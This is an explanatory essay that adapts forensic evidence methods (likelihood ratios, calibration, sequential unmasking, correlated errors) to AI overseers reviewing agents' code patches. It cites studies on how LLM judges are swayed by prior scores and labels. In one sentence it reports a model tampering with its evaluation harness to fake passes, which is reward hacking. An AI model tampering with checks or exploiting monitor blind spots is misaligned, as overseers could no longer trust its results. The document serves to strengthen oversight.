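The overseer's own reading of a patch is evidence to be weighed along with the other signals. The overseer will call some good patches "wrong" as well as bad ones, at different rates. Without those rates, nobody knows how strongly a reading of "wrong" suggests that a patch is bad.

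Lund and Iyer make this point with an invented juror, Alice, and a fingerprint expert, Bert. When Bert reports that two prints match, Alice accepts only the fact that he said so. She then asks how often he would say it if the prints came from the same finger, and how often if they did not. At first she assumes only that he has some skill. Averaging over all the error rates consistent with that assumption gives probabilities of 8/15 and 2/15, so his "identification" is worth 4, the ratio of the two. She then sees results from a real study, in which fingerprint examiners reported an identification in 3,663 of 5,969 comparisons of prints from the same finger, and in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers. With these figures, Bert's identification is worth 358.

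A verdict that sounds neutral can turn out to be evidence for one side when its rates are measured. In a study of cartridge cases that Lund and Iyer cite, examiners answered "inconclusive" for 11 of 1,090 pairs fired from the same gun and for 735 of 2,180 pairs fired from different guns. "Inconclusive" therefore had a ratio of about 1/33, which is fairly strong evidence that the guns differed. (Some laboratories restrict when an examiner may rule out a match, so policy may explain part of the difference.) An overseer's "unsure" could also be evidence for one side, so a developer should count it as a third verdict with its own ratio, and do the same for reviews that run out of time.

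If an overseer states a likelihood ratio, the ratio still has to be checked against counts from cases with known answers. Morrison criticises forensic practitioners who assign ratios by judgement and never do this. A model makes the same mistake when it writes "this finding is 20 times more likely if the patch is bad" without checking the number.

The rates depend on the overseer's set-up as well as the overseer itself. When Jeffries added the missing limits to the tool's output, the verifiers' false pass rate fell from 100% to zero without any change in the models. At 100%, an acceptance cannot have a ratio above 1, so it was no evidence that an answer was true. To give usable rates, tests must at least use the same model, instructions and tools as the real work.

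### From stated confidence to a likelihood ratio

An overseer can usually say how sure it is, and a confident "wrong" should count for more than a hesitant one. But the stated number can't be used directly in Bayes' rule. "95% sure that the patch is wrong" is a judgment made after weighing everything, so it already includes some unknown prior odds. It may also be badly calibrated.

The remedy is to treat the stated confidence as a score and use labelled cases to measure how strong that score is as evidence. Suppose the developer has 500 good and 500 bad patches. The overseer calls 100 of the good ones and 350 of the bad ones wrong, which gives the rates used above. It is at least 90% sure of that verdict for 20 of the good patches and 200 of the bad ones. A confident "wrong" therefore has a likelihood ratio of (20/500)/(200/500) = 0.10. A hesitant "wrong" covers the other 80 good and 150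 bad patches and has a ratio of 0.53, which is weak evidence. Taken literally, "95% sure that it is wrong" means odds of 0.053 that the patch works. With prior odds of 1.5, that would imply a ratio of 0.035, nearly three times as strong as the evidence supports.

Two standard methods do this without choosing the groups by hand. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, mentions both as ways to turn a comparison score into a ratio. Logistic regression fits a straight line,

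ln LR = a + b × s,

where s is the logarithm of the odds that the overseer stated. The fitting procedure gives the odds for the labelled set, so the developer must subtract the logarithm of that set's own ratio of good to bad cases. With equal numbers this is zero. If the stated odds were accurate for such a set, a would be 0 and b would be 1. For an overconfident overseer, b is smaller. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, the ratio is the square root of the stated odds, so "99% sure that it works" (odds of 99) is worth about 10.

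The other method, pool-adjacent-violators, assumes only that higher confidence never means weaker evidence. It sorts the labelled cases by confidence and merges neighbouring groups wherever the more confident group contains a smaller share of good patches. It then calculates a ratio for each final group from its counts, as in the example above. This follows the data more closely than a straight line, but it needs more cases. Also, if the top group has no bad patches, its ratio is infinite, which no finite test can justify.

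Forensic measurements show how much this correction can matter. Researchers score likelihood-ratio systems by a cost,

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over good items + average of log₂(1 + LR) over bad items],

which is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for a system that always reports a ratio of 1. (In forensic use, "good" and "bad" items are pairs from the same source and from different sources.) Vergeer compares two systems for matching glass fragments. The one without a final correction scored 0.15, and poor calibration caused about 70% of that cost. The one with a correction, on similar casework data from another laboratory, scored 0.021. On the same scale, the tests in the patch case score 0.63 and the overseer's reading 0.81, so both are weak by forensic standards.

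The correction ignores everything except the score. Two patches with the same stated confidence get the same ratio, even if one is in a programming language that the overseer reads poorly. Separate fits for different kinds of work would help, but each would be based on fewer cases.

### What a small test can show

Suppose the company writes a stricter test suite and tries it on 50 bad patches. It rejects all of them, and it still passes 95% of good ones. The observed false pass rate is zero, which would make a pass infinitely strong evidence. But a suite that lets through one bad patch in twenty would also have a fair chance of catching 50 in a row. The usual approach is to find the highest rate q that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time:

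(1 − q)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so q = 0.058.

The false pass rate could therefore be near 6%, so the developer can safely claim a ratio of only 0.95/0.058, or about 16. From prior odds of 1.5, a pass then gives a 96% chance that the patch works. With 500 bad patches and no false passes, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 160. A ratio of 1,000 would require about 3,150 bad patches with no false passes.

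This is a cautious limit, not a best estimate. Lund and Iyer instead average over all the rates consistent with the data. A simple version adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to the count, which puts the false pass rate at 1/52 and the ratio at about 49. The gap between 16 and 49 shows how imprecise an estimate from 50 cases is. An overseer guarding against serious mistakes should probably use the lower figure.

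Averaging also makes weight grow smoothly with testing, so there is no point at which a method suddenly becomes "validated". *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (Lund and Iyer, 2022) describes an expert who gives a conclusion in 95% of the cases where it is true and 5% of those where it is false. The conclusion is worth 2 to someone who has seen no test results, and its value climbs towards 19 (0.95/0.05) as results accumulate. By the simple rule above, it would be worth 10 after 20 tests of each kind and 16 after 100.

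Large ratios need far more data than moderate ones because they depend on counting rare errors. The fingerprint study included about 10,000 comparisons, but its ratio for an identification is based on only 6 mistakes. A 95% interval for a count of 6 runs from roughly 2 to 13, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 190 to 1,140. The ordinary test suite in the patch case is much easier to measure. If its 30% false pass rate came from 15 passes among 50 bad patches, the true rate would probably lie between 19% and 44%, and the ratio for a pass between 2.2 and 5.0. Across that range, the chance that the patch works varies only from about 76% to 88%.

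### The cap set by error

More testing cannot raise a ratio beyond what mistakes in the procedure allow. The clearest demonstration comes from DNA evidence, in Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*. A laboratory can report a match with an innocent person in two ways. The person may happen to share the DNA profile, which has the random match probability, RMP. Or the profiles may differ and the laboratory reports a match by mistake, which has the false positive probability, FPP. If the laboratory always reports a true match, the ratio is

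LR = 1 / [RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)].

When the random match probability is tiny, this ratio is almost exactly 1/FPP. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 1,000 times, a reported match on a profile that one person in a billion shares has a ratio of only about 1,000, instead of the billion it would have without laboratory errors. This selection from their figures for a one-in-a-billion profile shows the large effect on the posterior odds.

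| False positive probability | Posterior odds from prior odds of 2 to 1 | Posterior odds from prior odds of 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 0.1 |

The right-hand column could describe a suspect whom police found only by searching a database. With a false positive probability of 1 in 100, he is probably not the source, despite the reported match. Thompson and colleagues point out that courts demanded precise figures for random matches but almost never heard figures for laboratory error. They blame this partly on the fallacy that a 1% false positive probability makes a reported match 99% certain.

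In 1993 an Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of rape, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had not fully separated the victim's DNA from the attacker's, and the mixture looked like Durham's profile. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in 1997. Thompson and colleagues use the case to show that repeating a test may repeat the mistake.

The same formula should apply to an overseer's tools, though this is an inference from forensic practice. Let r be the chance that a bad patch satisfies the tests, and e the chance that the system reports a pass when the patch does not satisfy them, for instance because it tested an old version of the code or counted skipped tests as passed. The false pass rate is then r + e(1 − r). Suppose e is 1 in 200. For the ordinary test suite, where r is 0.30, the likelihood ratio for a pass drops only from 3.17 to 3.13. For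 a very thorough suite, where r is 1 in 10,000, it drops from 9,500 to about 186. Making that suite even more thorough would barely raise the ratio, so the developer would gain more by fixing the reporting errors. The same is probably true of formal proof checkers, whose own logic almost never fails.

Only errors that produce the reported result count towards the cap. A crash reported as a failure weakens a fail but not a pass. Tampering counts towards the cap on a pass because it can produce a false one. If bad patches falsely passed as often as the Qwen Team's model tampered with its evaluation harness (8.25% of attempts), a pass could not be worth more than about 12, however thorough the test suite.

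### Whose likelihood ratio?

A likelihood ratio rests on someone's probabilities, and the person who has to act may not share them. This is the objection that Lund and Iyer raised in 2017 against experts who report ratios to courts. Bayes' rule for a decision-maker is

posterior odds (decision-maker) = prior odds (decision-maker) × LR (decision-maker).

In their view, much forensic practice replaces the last term with LR (expert). They call this "indefensible" under the theory that is supposed to justify it, because the theory describes how one person should revise her own beliefs and does not cover passing a belief to somebody else. The expert may have considered different scenarios, given them different weights or chosen a different statistical model. In one of their examples, ten measurements of glass from a broken window and five from fragments on a suspect gave ratios of 196, 184 or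 72, depending only on how strongly the analyst smoothed the background data. An earlier version, *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Lund and Iyer, 2016), says that someone computing a ratio for her own use need only satisfy herself, but that computing one for another person brings greater responsibility.

In *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence: A closer look"*, Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) call this a straw man. They agree that a judge or jury must use their own ratio, and say that nobody has recommended otherwise. The expert explains how she reached her figure, the lawyers question her, and the court may accept, reject or adapt the figure. Gittelson and colleagues also deny that the expert's ratio could deviate from a "true" one, since any ratio describes someone's state of knowledge. And they worry that if experts may use ratios only where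 there is plenty of data, those with less data will feel free to abandon logic altogether.

The straw man charge is only partly fair. In 2022 Lund and Iyer answered it with quotations, including a 1992 paper's proposal that the expert tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". A listener would naturally take that as an instruction to multiply. Lund and Iyer also note that the substitution fails when two experts give different ratios for the same evidence, because the court cannot adopt both. But the two sides now agree on the principle.

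They still disagree about what the expert should report. Gittelson and colleagues want a likelihood ratio with an explanation of its basis, including validation results. Lund and Iyer accept any form of opinion if performance data come with it. In their example, an expert's stated ratio of a billion is worth only about 2 to a recipient who knows nothing about the expert's record. Instead of a summary error rate, Lund and Iyer would rather give that recipient a table showing the conditions and result of each test, with one row per test. Biedermann (2026), in *'Inconclusives'*, cites a similar warning that summary statistics lose information needed for rational decisions.

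For an AI overseer, the objection matters most when the overseer reports to someone else. In the patch case, the maintainer makes the decision, and she may know that the agent has recently changed or that the 60% figure comes from easier tasks. To adjust for this, she needs the rates, the number of cases behind them and the kind of patches tested, not just "3.17". The objection is serious with 50 test cases but makes little practical difference with several thousand similar ones, because with enough relevant data, people who start with different assumptions end up close to the same observed ratio.

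An overseer that decides by itself uses its own ratio and has nothing to hand over. It still has to compare the posterior odds with a threshold, which the developer has to set according to how bad each kind of error is. If merging a broken patch is ten times as bad as holding back a working one, the odds that the patch works must exceed 10, and a pass alone leaves them at 4.75. When the verdict is a training reward, the developer has to examine the rates before training starts.

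An overseer is in Alice's position when a sub-agent, like Bert, reports that it is "99% sure that this log is clean." The overseer should set the 99% aside and use a ratio calculated from the sub-agent's record on logs with known answers. If no such record exists, it should give the claim little weight.

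## Keeping the overseer's own reading independent

An overseer that already knows a patch has passed its tests may read the patch less critically, so that its verdict partly repeats the test result. Forensic scientists call this contextual bias, a change in judgment caused by information that is irrelevant or arrives too early. A test result is relevant to whether the patch works, but the developer will count it separately, so it should not also influence the overseer's reading. The forensic remedy is for the examiner to record a verdict on the evidence itself before learning anything else.

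### What a swayed reading is worth

The invented rates for the patch case show how much the bias can matter. Without the test result, a reading of "right" has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.30, or 2.67. Suppose the overseer first learns that the tests passed, and that this makes it drop a share d of the objections it would otherwise have raised. Then

LR("right") = (0.80 + 0.20d) / (0.30 + 0.70d).

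With d = 0.5, the ratio is 0.90/0.65, or 1.38. A developer who did not know about the dropped objections would multiply the prior odds of 1.5 by 3.17 for the pass and by 2.67 for the reading, and get odds of 12.7 that the patch works. The correct odds are 6.6. (Both figures assume that the tests and the reading err independently.) The threshold for merging was 10, between the two, so the developer would wrongly merge the patch.

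A verdict of "wrong" keeps its ratio of 0.29, because the swayed overseer drops the same share of its objections to good and bad patches. But it gives that verdict less often, objecting to 35% of the bad patches that pass the tests instead of 70%.

### Fingerprint examiners given misleading context

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague then presented the pair as the prints that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case, which implied that they did not match. The experts had agreed months before to be tested covertly at some point, but did not know that this was the test. They were told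 to ignore the background and judge only the prints, but three now declared a definite non-match, one found too little information to decide, and only one repeated the original verdict.

Examiners also contradict themselves when no one has given them a misleading story. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which experts who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least four out of five experts changing their conclusions is about 1 in 2,000, so ordinary inconsistency is an unlikely explanation. However, the sample is tiny and the false context was unusually strong.

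Less dramatic context seems to have a smaller effect. In Dror and Charlton's *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), six experts re-examined prints from their own old cases. Some prints came with misleading case information, such as a confession, while a control set did not. The experts changed 6 of 48 decisions (12.5%), close to the 10% expected without misleading context. Changes were most common when the comparison was difficult and the experts had extra information. An overseer is probably most prone to the same bias when a patch is hard to judge, which is also when the developer most needs its independent view.

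### Rankings from a search system

The closest forensic precedent for a tool swaying its user is the fingerprint search. The system compares a crime-scene print with a database and returns a list of candidates, most similar first. An examiner then compares each candidate with the crime-scene print. In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave 23 working examiners 3,680 such lists, 55,200 comparisons in all, as part of what the examiners took to be routine casework. The researchers placed the true match at the top of the list, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom, or left it out.

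According to the published abstract, a true match's position in the list affected how often examiners missed it. The full report, Dror and Wertheim's *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011), gives a more qualified result. Examiners missed 26.2% of true matches at the top of the list, 28.3% near the top, 31.3% near the bottom and 26.3% at the bottom, but these differences were not statistically significant. However, examiners spent longer on a print when it was at the top, and they made more errors when they compared prints quickly. In quick comparisons, they were more likely to miss a match lower in the list than one at the top.

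Two other experiments in the report gave less consistent results. In one, the researchers shuffled the candidates, so the rank and score beside a print were meaningless, and the odds of missing a true match rose by about 47%. In the other, the position of the true match did not significantly affect misses or comparison time.

False identifications were concentrated in the first two places on the list. Some occurred even when the true match was further down, which Dror and Wertheim take as evidence that the ranking itself misled examiners. This is plausible, but the top candidates also looked most like the crime-scene print, so resemblance could explain part of the pattern. The main experiment also produced only 49 false identifications, and 37 of them may have been clerical slips.

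Artificially spreading out the similarity scores had little effect on the fingerprint examiners, but in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, random scores did bias people's judgments. Participants compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates, and thought a candidate looked more like the perpetrator if the software had supposedly found a closer match. All the candidates were innocent, yet 74% of the participants identified one of them as the perpetrator. A tool's score may therefore change how the evidence itself looks to the user, as well as how much weight the user gives the tool.

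### Sequential unmasking

Sequential unmasking controls the order in which an examiner receives information. The idea dates from *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 letter on DNA interpretation, and a 2015 version called Linear Sequential Unmasking extended it to comparisons such as fingerprints. The examiner first studies only the crime-scene trace and records its features, then sees the suspect's print or DNA profile. The method also limits how far the examiner may later revise this first analysis, according to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, and requires a record of any change.

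The order matters because even relevant information can distort an examination. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked examiners whether crime-scene prints were good enough to compare at all. The examiners were more likely to say yes when a non-matching print was beside the crime-scene print, even if the crime-scene print was very poor. *Biased and Biasing* recounts that the FBI moved towards examining the crime-scene print first after it matched the Madrid bomber's print to an innocent American lawyer.

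In 2021, Dror and Kukucka expanded the method into LSU-E, which covers any forensic decision, including those that involve no comparison. LSU-E orders information by three criteria. Biasing power is how strongly an item might push the examiner towards a conclusion, objectivity is how little its meaning depends on who interprets it, and relevance is how essential it is to the task. The examiner starts with the evidence itself, then moves on to whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned this into a worksheet that rates items from 1 to 5, with lower ratings for items the examiner should see early. The table below gives some of their suggested ratings. The last column is an inference about how each item corresponds to the patch case.

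| Forensic information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Nearest equivalent in the patch case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime-scene sample | 1 | 3 | 1 | The patch |
| Search-system rankings | 4 | 4 | 3 | The test result |
| Results of similar past cases | 4 | 3 | 3 | The agent's record of 60% good patches |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 | Another overseer's verdict |
| Explicit suggestion of the conclusion | 4 | 4 | 5 | The agent's claim that it fixed the bug |

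The match is imperfect, partly because a test result is usually more objective than a similarity ranking. Anyone can see which input the program handled and what came out. For rankings, Quigley-McBride and colleagues recommend that a second analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates. The examiner compares them in random order, records a verdict, and only then sees the ranks. An examiner who then changes the verdict must justify the change in writing.

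The Forensic Science Regulator's *Cognitive Bias Effects Relevant to Forensic Science Examinations* (2020) recommends a similar division of labour, in which the analyst receives only the information the analysis requires and a case manager holds the wider context. A short program could act as the case manager for an AI overseer.

Direct evidence that sequencing reduces bias is limited, and one experiment found no benefit. *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) describes a study in which 308 lay people used a standard scoring tool to assess the risk that a fictitious offender would reoffend. Some saw only relevant information, some saw irrelevant information before using the tool, and some saw it afterwards. The irrelevant information biased final judgments equally whether people saw it before or after using the tool.

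Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that LSU-E would exclude irrelevant information altogether. They also pointed out that participants in the study learned the correct score after using the tool, which no real assessor would. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that psychological assessors often have no clear rule for what is irrelevant, and that the feedback gave all participants the same starting point. The objection is a fair defence of LSU-E as a whole, but the result still means that delaying a biasing item may not protect an overseer's final verdict. But the item cannot change a verdict already on record, so the developer should not let a later verdict replace the first.

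### AI judges shown verdicts and labels

The most detailed evidence on AI judges concerns the effect of showing them an earlier score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the scoring rules. Another also described the answer as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers chose that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it revealed nothing about the answer's quality, but the judge couldn't know this. The table shows how much the added information changed the average score and the share of answers that passed.

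| Model | Change in score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Scores fell in every model, but the drop for Llama-3.1-8B could be chance, as could the rises in pass rate for the last two models. The experiment did not isolate the prior score, so the full effect also includes the word "revision" and the attempt number.

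Code review was the least affected task, with an average drop of 0.05 points compared with about 0.3 for the other three. This is mildly reassuring for the patch case, but there were only five code-review texts and the models varied widely on them. The experiment also used only failing prior scores, so it does not show whether a good score would raise a judge's verdict as much as a failing one lowers it.

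A second experiment used real message-screening decisions with labels checked by humans. A small Llama model had mislabelled 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages without seeing the wrong label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. For another 219 messages, which the Llama model had labelled correctly, the researchers supplied a wrong label. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it adopted the false label for 17 (10.2%) of the 167 messages it had got right without it. If an overseer dropped its objections at a similar rate after seeing a pass, d would be about 0.1 and a "right" would be worth about 2.2 instead of 2.67.

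Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried two instructions, but neither fully removed the bias, so the most reliable safeguard is to leave the earlier verdict out. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased GPT-4.1's drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points in a scoring test on one summary. A warning to disregard earlier scores and revision details did not reduce the drop in that test either (0.46). The warning worked better on correctly labelled messages, where accuracy was 74.4% with or without the false label, but the correction rate on mislabelled messages still fell from 29.7% to 22.5% when the wrong label was present.

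Author labels can change verdicts too. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that judges most commonly raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another's, whoever had produced it. Without labels, most judges at first seemed to prefer their own work, but this preference disappeared once the study controlled for the quality of the work and each judge's strictness. Even a filename can act as a label. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found a small but lasting preference for texts attributed to humans over texts attributed to AI models, plus a less predictable effect that depended on the particular text and was often larger.

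A judge's written reasons may not reveal such influences. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes a test in which the experimenter attaches a label such as "EXPERT" or "LLM" to an answer, then records whether the verdict changes and whether the judge's justification mentions the label. If the label changed the verdict but the justification doesn't mention it, the justification is an unreliable account of why the judge reached that verdict.

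No AI judge in these experiments saw a confidence score or the examined system's own explanation of its work, so we can only infer that an agent's claim "I fixed the bug" would sway an overseer. The inference seems reasonable because the claim is both an earlier verdict and a statement about authorship.

### A blind first reading of the patch

Adapted to the patch case, sequential unmasking could work as follows. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on AI overseers.

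1. A program holds all the material and controls what the overseer receives.
2. A fresh copy of the overseer, with no memory of earlier reviews, gets the bug report and the unpatched code. It writes down what a working fix must do, which here is to keep every name in its own column. Doing this first prevents the patch from influencing the standard by which the overseer judges it.
3. The copy then gets the patch and may read any file in the project except the tests. It does not see the test results, the agent's account, the agent's name or any other review, and it does not run anything yet.
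4. It records a verdict, a confidence, the reason, and what would change its mind.
5. The program releases further items one at a time in a fixed order, starting with the names that the test suite contains. The test results come next, followed by the agent's account. Another overseer's verdict comes last, if at all.
6. After each item, the copy records its verdict and confidence again and explains any change.

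The overseer sees what the tests contain before it sees their results, because the contents bias its reading less. A list of test names doesn't suggest a verdict, but it lets the overseer work out what a pass would mean before it knows whether the patch passed. The overseer never sees the agent's record of 60% good patches. The calculation already uses that record as the prior odds, so it would be counted twice if the overseer also considered it.

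The log for the export patch might look like this.

| Item released | Verdict | Reason recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report, code and patch | Wrong, 80% sure | A name with both a comma and a quotation mark would break the row, unless other code handles quotation marks first |
| Names in the test suite | Wrong, 80% sure | No name contains both |
| All tests passed | Wrong, 75% sure | The pass rules out some other faults, but not this one |
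| Agent's account | Wrong, 75% sure | It says the bug is fixed but does not mention quotation marks |

The first row is the overseer's own reading. Its 80% confidence places it among the hesitant "wrong" verdicts, which have a ratio of 0.53 on the invented rates. The later rows show how the overseer responds to context. If its confidence had fallen from 80% to 30% when the tests passed, the log would show a problem, because no test covers the flaw it described. A developer could require the overseer to address the reason given in its first verdict whenever it changes its mind, and escalate the cases where it does not.

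Releasing items one at a time helps identify what caused a change, but reconsidering can also change a verdict, so a control is needed to separate the two effects. Suppose the developer takes 200 patches that the overseer called wrong on a blind reading and gives each, with that first verdict, to two more copies of the overseer. The developer tells one copy that the tests passed and just asks the other to look again. If 20 objections disappear in the first group and 8 in the second, learning that the tests passed removed about 12 of the 200, which makes d about 6%. At the nine cents per review that Shen and colleagues paid, the 400 extra reviews would cost $36.

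The procedure also creates its own anchor, because the copy can see its first verdict while it considers later items. Kapetanovic and colleagues warn that a judge's earlier score can persist in this way, so an overseer may keep a first reading that new evidence has refuted. To check for this, the developer can give the same items to another fresh copy without the first verdict and compare the results. The developer should not, however, count that copy's verdict as an independent reading.

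### When context is needed

Hiding information can also cause errors. Freeman and Strömmer's *Re* (2021), a letter responding to the paper on LSU-E, uses the example of George Floyd, whom a police officer killed by kneeling on his neck. To avoid bias, the pathologist chose not to watch the video of the restraint before the autopsy. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a "pivotal starting point" and that investigators should never hide them. Dror and Kukucka had acknowledged that sequencing could impede such an investigation, and they appear not to have published a reply to the letter.

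An overseer that saw only the changed lines of the export patch would be in a similar position. It could raise a false alarm about quotation marks that other code already handles. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a reviewer did better with the whole repository. The blind reader should therefore have the bug report, the specification and the code, but at first it should not see anyone else's conclusion about the patch.

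Deciding what to withhold from an overseer is harder when a conclusion is also good evidence. Dror and Wertheim think an accurate search ranking may help examiners more than it biases them, so they call for research that weighs the two effects and do not recommend hiding rankings on the basis of their experiments. An overseer with measured error rates can avoid part of this trade-off by making its first reading without seeing the test result. The developer can still use the result afterwards by combining it with that reading through the result's likelihood ratio. But a failed test often shows where to look, and an overseer that doesn't know about it may miss the fault.

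Freeman and Strömmer propose a second check to complement sequencing. The investigator imagines the same facts with a different victim and assailant and asks whether the conclusion would change. If it would, the identities have biased the investigation. People can only imagine this swap, but a developer can test it by giving two fresh copies of the overseer the same patch under different authors' names. The results would show which details are worth hiding, so the developer would not have to rely on ratings borrowed from forensic work.

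### Errors that blinding leaves in place

A fresh copy has no memory of the test result or the agent's claim, but it is the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge. In the message-screening experiment, GPT-4.1 gave 65.8% of the mislabelled messages the same wrong label as the Llama model had, even when it saw no earlier label. With the wrong label in the prompt, the figure rose to 81.5%. Removing the label would therefore have prevented some of these errors, but most would have occurred anyway.

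Human examiners have the same limitation. In *Putting bias into context* (2016), people compared fingerprints without outside information about the case, yet the familiarity of the prints still affected their accuracy. The material itself can also reveal its source. *Same Text, Different Filename* notes that typical AI phrasing and rhythm are harder to remove than a filename, so an overseer who isn't told which model wrote a patch may still recognise it.

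Removing labels can also affect judgments. The same study found that judges often treated texts without an informative label worse than texts attributed to either a person or an AI model. If overseers do this too, the developer would have to measure their error rates again with the labels removed.

In the patch case, the overseer may misunderstand how the export code treats quotation marks. Every fresh copy of the overseer would then probably raise the same false alarm, however carefully the developer controlled what it saw. Exporting a name that contains both a comma and a quotation mark would expose the mistake.

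## Combining the signals and settling conflicts

The overseer of the export patch now has two findings that point in opposite directions. Its own blind reading is "wrong", but the tests passed. If the two err independently, Bayes' rule needs only one more multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR(tests) × LR(reading).

Since 60% of this agent's patches work, the prior odds are 1.5. With likelihood ratios of 3.17 for the pass and 0.29 for the reading, the posterior odds are 1.36, so the patch has a 58% chance of working. The two findings nearly cancel out. If the reading had been "right", the odds would be 12.7 and the chance 93%.

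The ratio of 0.29 is for a bare verdict of "wrong". The overseer was only 80% sure, so its objection was hesitant, and hesitant objections have a ratio of 0.53, which would put the chance at 72%. Using 0.29 is simpler and leads to the same decision.

### When the signals err together

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the errors are independent within each group. Among bad patches, the overseer must be as likely to object to those that pass the tests as to those that fail, and the same must hold among good patches. This is often untrue, because a fault that slips past a test suite may also be hard to spot by reading. The exact formula uses the reading's rates among patches that passed:

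LR(pass and "wrong") = LR(pass) × P("wrong" | works, passed) / P("wrong" | does not work, passed).

Suppose the overseer flags 70% of all bad patches but only 40% of the bad ones that pass the tests. It still flags 20% of good patches, whatever the test result. The table gives the counts for 1,000 patches, 600 of them good.

| Tests | Reading | Good patches | Bad patches if independent | Chance the patch works | Bad patches if dependent | Chance the patch works |
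|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | "Right" | 456 | 36 | 93% | 72 | 86% |
| Pass | "Wrong" | 114 | 84 | 58% | 48 | 70% |
| Fail | "Right" | 24 | 84 | 22% | 48 | 33% |
| Fail | "Wrong" | 6 | 196 | 3% | 232 | 3% |

The overseer objects to 280 of the 400 bad patches in both versions, so testing the overseer alone would not reveal the difference. But the share of bad patches that both the tests and the overseer miss doubles from 9% to 18%. Agreement between the tests and the overseer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. An objection to a patch that passes the tests is also weaker evidence, because this overseer seldom catches what the tests miss.

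Dependence can also raise the share of passing bad patches that an overseer catches. An overseer could flag 90% of the bad patches that pass the tests, and fewer of those that fail, and have the same overall rate of 70%. A patch that passed the tests and drew no objection would then have a 97% chance of being good, while an objection to a passing patch would lower that chance to 51%. A developer choosing between overseers should therefore compare how many passing bad patches each one catches. This takes a large labelled set, because only about 15 of 50 bad patches would pass the tests, and the 40% would be estimated from 6 objections.

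With more findings, the error from assuming independence can become very large. In *Casing the Joint* (2026), van Leeuwen and Hampson modelled a real Dutch supermarket robbery as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. Three findings connected the defendant's car to the robber's: the brand, some specific characteristics and a witness's description. Adding the brand raised the probability of guilt from 0.73 to 0.87. The other two findings have ratios of 12 and 14 on their own. Multiplying by both ratios would have raised the probability above 0.999, but in the network it rose only to 0.89. All three findings bear on whether the car was the defendant's, so whichever is added first accounts for most of the increase. Van Leeuwen and Hampson estimated the probabilities themselves, so the results illustrate the logic and are not measurements.

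### Correlated errors in AI models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured dependence between models by taking multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong answer. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so a stronger overseer could make fewer errors overall, but those errors could be more like other models' errors. Part of the agreement may arise because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

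That measure doesn't work for pass-or-fail verdicts, because two overseers that are both wrong about an item must have given the same answer. A developer should instead count the bad items that both overseers pass and compare that count with the number expected if each overseer passed bad items independently at its own rate.

Using a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialised "decision models" at grading work against written criteria. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort. A second decision model, from another vendor and with a different base model, showed correlated errors on six of seven sets of graded items. Cascades, in which one judge passes some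 cases to another, brought only small gains. The study could not determine whether the shared errors came from shared training, overly literal reading of the criteria or conventions that the human graders never wrote down.

The usual formula for averaging correlated measurements shows why extra judges add so little. If every pair among n judges has correlation ρ, their average is as stable as that of

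n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In the dependent version of the patch case, the correlation between the tests and the reading on bad patches is 0.43. Ten judges with that correlation would be worth about two, and no number of them could be worth more than 2.3.

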